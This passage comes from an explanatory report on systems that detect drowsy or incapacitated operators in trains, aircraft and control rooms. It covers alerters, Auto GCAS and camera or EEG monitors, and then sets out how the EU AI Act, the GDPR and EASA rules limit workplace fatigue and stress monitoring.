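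If each prompt had an independent 50% chance of getting a reflex response, four in a row would happen only about 6% of the time. But the prompts aren't independent, because a sleepy person who has reset the device by habit once is more likely to do it again. Another post on the Trains Magazine forum describes a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, that the locomotive's alerter did not prevent. The engineer had been fighting sleep for at least 45 minutes.

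Experiments have not settled whether railroad engineers respond less to an alert after hearing it many times. Researchers did not observe this effect in simulator studies funded by the US Federal Railroad Administration (2024), but they tested only a few engineers, and a short session can't reproduce years of pressing the same button.

To avoid needless prompts, alerters also treat ordinary driving as a response. The US regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the timer to reset when the engineer moves certain controls, such as the throttle. Sounding the horn resets it too, but many locomotives can sound the horn automatically as they approach a level crossing. A safety notice in the Federal Register (2015) warns that this automatic horn can interfere with the alerter. The horn may then reset the timer even when the engineer is asleep.

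### Certainty or a chance to cancel

| System | What triggers it | Can the operator stop it? | Harm from a false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A predicted collision with the ground that leaves no time to wait | Yes, with an override | A sudden pull-up, perhaps in the middle of an attack |
| Autoland | A button, or no response after erratic flying or an emergency descent | Yes, at any time | An unplanned landing, disrupted traffic and a blocked runway |
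| Dead-man's control | A foot or hand that moves out of position | Only by keeping the control in position, since braking starts immediately | An emergency stop that may injure passengers |
| Vigilance device | No control movements and no answer to a prompt | Yes, during the light and the alarm | One button press, or a needless stop if an alert driver misses the prompt |

These systems keep false takeovers rare in two ways. Auto GCAS waits until a collision is almost certain. Autoland and vigilance devices can act on weaker evidence because an alert operator has time to respond, so most false alarms end before they do much harm.

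The dead-man's control has neither advantage. A brief slip of the foot could stop the train, so designers have a reason to make the pedal easy to hold down, and drivers have a reason to wedge it.

### Awake, responsive and in danger

In August 2024, the driver of a New Zealand freight train passed two stop signals at Kereone station and entered a section of track without permission. Another rail vehicle was in the loop beside the main line, but nobody was hurt. According to *Rail inquiry RO-2024-104* (2026), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), the driver had been using a personal phone, misread the signals and did not expect other traffic.

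A vigilance device would probably not have helped, because the driver was awake and could have answered its prompts. The investigators concluded that existing engineering controls, which the railway had not fully adopted, could have prevented the incident. A system that brakes a train when it passes a stop signal, for example, doesn't depend on how alert the driver appears.

A system that monitors the vehicle's path can act only on hazards it has information about. In October 2023, three linked track-maintenance machines derailed in Auckland's Purewa tunnel because workers had removed the rails inside. TAIC's *Derailment report rules don't keep overstretched workers safe* explains that critical staff were overloaded and unsupported, and that neither train control nor the crew knew about the gap. The driver of the first machine saw it too late to stop. A computer that compared the machines'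 path with an ordinary track map would have missed the gap too.

Before the staff authorised the trip, a workload monitor might have shown that they needed help. It could not have detected the missing rails, so a compulsory check of the track would have been a more direct safeguard. Overload is also hard to detect from a lack of response, because an overloaded operator may be using the controls constantly.

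### Where a state estimate could add time

An estimate of the operator's state could start the response earlier. Suppose a vigilance device waits 45 seconds after the last control movement, shows a light for 5 seconds and sounds an alarm for 5 more. If the driver collapses just after moving a control, the brakes come on 55 seconds later. A camera that detected 3 seconds of closed eyes could turn on the light immediately, and the brakes would come on after 13 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a train travels about 1.3 kilometres in the 42 seconds saved.

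In this design, the camera changes only the timing of the prompt, and the vehicle still brakes only if the driver fails to answer. After a false reading, an alert driver has to press a button once. If the camera can no longer detect the driver, the ordinary timer keeps running.

That fallback is necessary with current equipment. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed camera with nine engineers in a locomotive simulator, five of whom also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera lost their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they grew tired. The glasses lost track of one engineer's pupils for five minutes. Neither device gave the continuous, high-quality data needed to assess an engineer minute by minute, though Dunn and colleagues expect that a fully integrated system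 could one day apply the brakes.

Detecting early that a fighter pilot is unconscious could allow the aircraft to recover with more height to spare. But a false reading could trigger a takeover that pulls an alert pilot out of an intended dive, and in an emergency there may be no time to prompt the pilot first.

Even when there is time, a prompt can confirm that a driver has collapsed but not that a driver is overloaded, because an overloaded driver can still press the button.

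## European law on reading workers' states

An overloaded operator can still press a button, so a system that looks for overload has to measure the person. EU law limits what employers may infer from such measurements and how they may use the results. The main law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024, which bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others it classes as high-risk. Data-protection and employment law also apply.

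### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and binds employers as well as vendors. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but the guidelines are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

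The guidelines use "workplace" broadly, to include cars and to cover trainees, contractors and self-employed people. A lorry driver's cab is therefore a workplace, but a family car on a private trip is not.

The ban covers only inferring emotions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include EEG, heartbeats, eye tracking, voice and typing rhythm. A workload forecast based only on traffic, such as the number of aircraft in a sector, falls outside the ban because it uses no data about the person.

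"Emotion" also has a broad meaning, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Its example is a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

Another recital justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds, describing emotion recognition as unreliable, not specific enough and hard to generalise. Workload classifiers share these weaknesses, so the same objections apply to inferring overload, even if the ban doesn't extend that far.

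### Drowsy, overloaded, stressed or disengaged

The same camera or EEG cap could produce any of four outputs, with different legal results:

| Output | Does it count as an emotion? | May an employer infer it from biometric data? |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy | No, it is a physical state | Yes |
| Overloaded | Probably not, but the guidelines don't mention it | Probably, if the score doesn't also measure an emotion |
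| Stressed | Treated like one | Only where stress poses a specific danger |
| Disengaged | Boredom does; the direction of someone's gaze does not | Gaze, yes; boredom, only where it poses a specific danger |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a car system that detects drowsiness or sudden illness and then alerts the driver or stops the car. The draft does not count this system as emotion recognition.

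Overload is harder to classify because it is neither a bodily condition, like pain, nor a feeling. Estimating workload alone is therefore probably lawful. But many classifiers are trained on labels from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which includes frustration as one of its six factors. The European Commission names frustration as an emotion in an example about video games, so a classifier trained on the full score learns partly to detect an emotion. Developers could avoid this problem by leaving frustration out of the label.

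The rules on stress are much stricter. Employers may not monitor general stress levels at work, even for health or safety reasons, and may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression. The European Commission would allow them to measure anxiety or boredom only if high stress or poor concentration posed a specific danger, for example to someone handling dangerous machines or chemicals.

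A controller's mistake can also kill people, so an air traffic service could argue that this exception covers control rooms. It would still have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. That would be difficult today because traffic forecasts can already predict many peaks without sensors, and stress alone does not show that a controller needs help.

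Under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, but it may track where students look during an online exam. By the same reasoning, an employer may detect that a driver's eyes have left the road, but needs the safety exception to infer that the driver is bored.

An EEG engagement score could reflect boredom or sleepiness, and renaming the score may not resolve whether the ban applies. The Commission warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". A vendor that sells a boredom detector as a "vigilance monitor" should expect the same objection unless it can show that the score measures sleepiness.

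### When a permitted system is high-risk

A system that the ban does not cover may still be high-risk. Emotion recognition allowed under the safety exception always falls within a high-risk category, which would include a stress monitor for chemical workers. A drowsiness or workload monitor can be high-risk under employment or product-safety rules.

The employment rules cover AI meant to evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, allocate tasks by personal traits or behaviour, or decide matters such as pay, hours and dismissal. In a draft, the European Commission proposes to exclude systems used "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons. A footnote applies this to measurements of fatigue, brain waves and heart rate. These may make a system high-risk if the employer uses them to judge performance, but not if their only purpose is medical or safety-related. McCann FitzGerald's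 *Employment Spotlight* dates the draft to 19 May 2026, with comments open until 23 June.

The word "exclusively" could be a problem for an assistant like CODA, because safety is not the system's only purpose if a provider sells it partly to let controllers handle more flights. The assistant would also move flights according to one controller's mental state. The draft distinguishes personal traits from neutral reasons for assigning work, such as availability or a forklift permit, and momentary overload fits neither category well.

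Adding a human reviewer, as Guardian does, would not change a system's classification, because that depends on what the system is for.

The product-safety route covers AI that is a safety component of a product needing a third-party safety assessment. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people. Unlike IEC 61508, this definition sets no failure rate, so a camera like Croydon's could legally be a safety component even without a safety integrity level.

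### The new dates

The July amendments delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

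A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A fatigue monitor bought in 2027 could therefore remain in use for years without the oversight that the Act requires of a newer model.

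### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
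- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. In the gauge experiment, people who knew that their aid gave false alarms still acted on some of them. An overseer who has evidence to check, such as a video of the driver's eyes, is better able to catch a mistake.

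The Article also addresses too much trust in AI outputs but not too little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses "automation bias" to mean too much trust. Nurses who receive hundreds of useless alarms have the opposite problem, because they learn to distrust them. A supervisor who dismisses every alert, including a true one, is using a power that Article 14 provides.

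Stopping the system can also be dangerous. If a controller switched off an assistant like CODA during a traffic peak, the controller would get all its flights back at once. To halt in a safe state, the system would have to return them gradually or pass them to someone else. The choice of overseer also matters, because an overloaded controller has little attention for supervising software, and a pilot confused by lack of oxygen might cancel an automatic landing that the aircraft needs.

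### Health data and the worth of consent

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. The European Commission points out that data count as biometric under the GDPR only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, a condition the AI Act's definition does not include. An EEG workload score may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

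This rarely frees the employer from the GDPR's stricter rules, because those rules also cover health data. A recording of brain waves or heart rhythm can reveal epilepsy or heart disease, even if the software's only output is "drowsy". The GDPR forbids employers to process health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law or occupational medicine. Employers must also collect no more data than they need, delete it when they no longer need it, and not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A short clip of each suspected microsleep is easier to justify than a recording of the whole shift.

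Consent means little when an employer asks for it. Under the GDPR, people must give it freely and can withdraw it at any time. A driver who would lose the shift by refusing cannot consent freely, and a safety system cannot depend on permission that the driver can withdraw. Consent carries more weight in a volunteer trial, where people can refuse without penalty. In a footnote, the Commission states that emotion recognition under the safety exception will "require also consent" under data-protection law, as well as consultation with workers or their representatives. But consent cannot replace the exception, because the ban applies even when workers agree.

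Medical confidentiality limits who may see the data. Under the occupational-medicine exception, someone bound by professional secrecy must process the data or take responsibility for the processing. A company doctor normally tells the employer whether a worker is fit for the job, but not the diagnosis. Showing a supervisor a live heart trace would bypass the doctor, while the message "needs relief now" would reveal much less.

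National laws and collective agreements may protect workers further. A separate EU directive on platform work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, applies from December 2026. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Overload is more clearly a psychological state than an emotion, so a ride-hailing company might not be allowed to monitor it even where a lorry company could.

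### Aviation's own rules

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI safety components in aircraft and other aviation products. Instead, EU authorities must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The July amendments added this duty to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation-safety law.

EASA has started this work by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

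The notice is a proposal and does not bind airlines or air traffic services. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA issues that notice, airlines cannot know what the framework would require of a fatigue camera in the cockpit.

EASA sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. Crew and controller monitors could fall at any of its four levels:

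| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Recording fatigue scores for research |
| 1 | Assists a person | Telling a pilot or supervisor about drowsiness |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Moving flights to an AI while the controller can take them back |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention at the time | Landing the aircraft after the pilot collapses |

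The European Cockpit Association wants AI in aviation to be open to scrutiny and its workings to be accessible after a failure. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. This standard would be hard to meet with many of the neural networks that classify EEG. It would be easy to meet with a timer that reacts when a pilot stops touching the controls, although the timer detects far less.

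### Discipline, licences and hidden fatigue

Employers and regulators have a good safety argument for sharing fatigue data. Fatigue events became less common in the Australian lorry fleet after the employer received reports, and in Croydon after the tram operator used the data to redesign its rosters. If the alerts had gone only to the drivers, neither company would have had this information.

Workers and their unions fear that employers will also use workload monitoring for discipline. Pilots also worry about losing the medical certificate they need to keep flying. If a monitor gives one false alarm of incapacitation per 10,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year for 30 years can expect 2.4 false alarms, and about nine in ten such pilots would have at least one. If each alarm led to a medical investigation, even a monitor this accurate would put most healthy pilots' careers at risk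 at some point.

Such fears can also lead workers to hide their fatigue, which makes the monitoring less effective.

The AI Act protects workers less against misuse of fatigue data than against misuse of stress data. When an employer measures stress under the safety exception, the European Commission rules out any other use of the results, including performance reviews. Fatigue is not an emotion, so this rule does not cover it. The Act does not prohibit an employer from disciplining a driver over fatigue scores, but doing so makes the system high-risk. Data-protection and labour law may still prohibit such discipline.

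An employer who uses a safety camera for appraisals may also take on the legal duties of the system's provider, because the new use makes the system high-risk. The vendor can refuse to hand over the technical documentation if it clearly ruled out such use when it sold the product.

European rules require airlines to analyse recordings from larger aircraft for safety problems, in a programme that must be non-punitive and must protect the source of the data. An employer could reassure workers by running fatigue monitoring on the same terms, with exceptions agreed in advance for deliberate misconduct.

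### Which uses remain open

The table combines the ban with the Commission's draft on high-risk systems. Data-protection law applies in every case.

| Use of the score | Drowsiness or fatigue | Stress or boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback in training | Open | Open if it has no effect on the person's job |
| Alert to the worker alone | Open | Only for a specific danger |
| Alert to a supervisor, who can send relief | Open if purely for safety | Only for a specific danger |
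| Changing everyone's roster | Open if purely for safety | Only to reduce the danger that justified the monitoring |
| Moving tasks to a colleague or a machine | Open if purely for safety; probably high-risk if it also serves productivity | Only for a specific danger, and high-risk |
| Appraisal, pay or discipline | High-risk, and other laws may forbid it | Banned |

A safety decision can also become an employment decision. Sending a tired driver home is a safety measure, but if the driver loses pay every time, the camera also affects earnings, which the European Commission counts among the terms of employment. Paying the driver for the rest of the shift would keep the safety decision separate from earnings and give the driver less reason to hide the next episode.

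A private alert is the easiest use to defend in law, but it can still ground a pilot. European rules forbid pilots to fly when they know of a decrease in their medical fitness that might make them unable to fly safely. A pilot whose monitor detects an irregular heartbeat may therefore have to stop flying, even if the airline never sees the reading.
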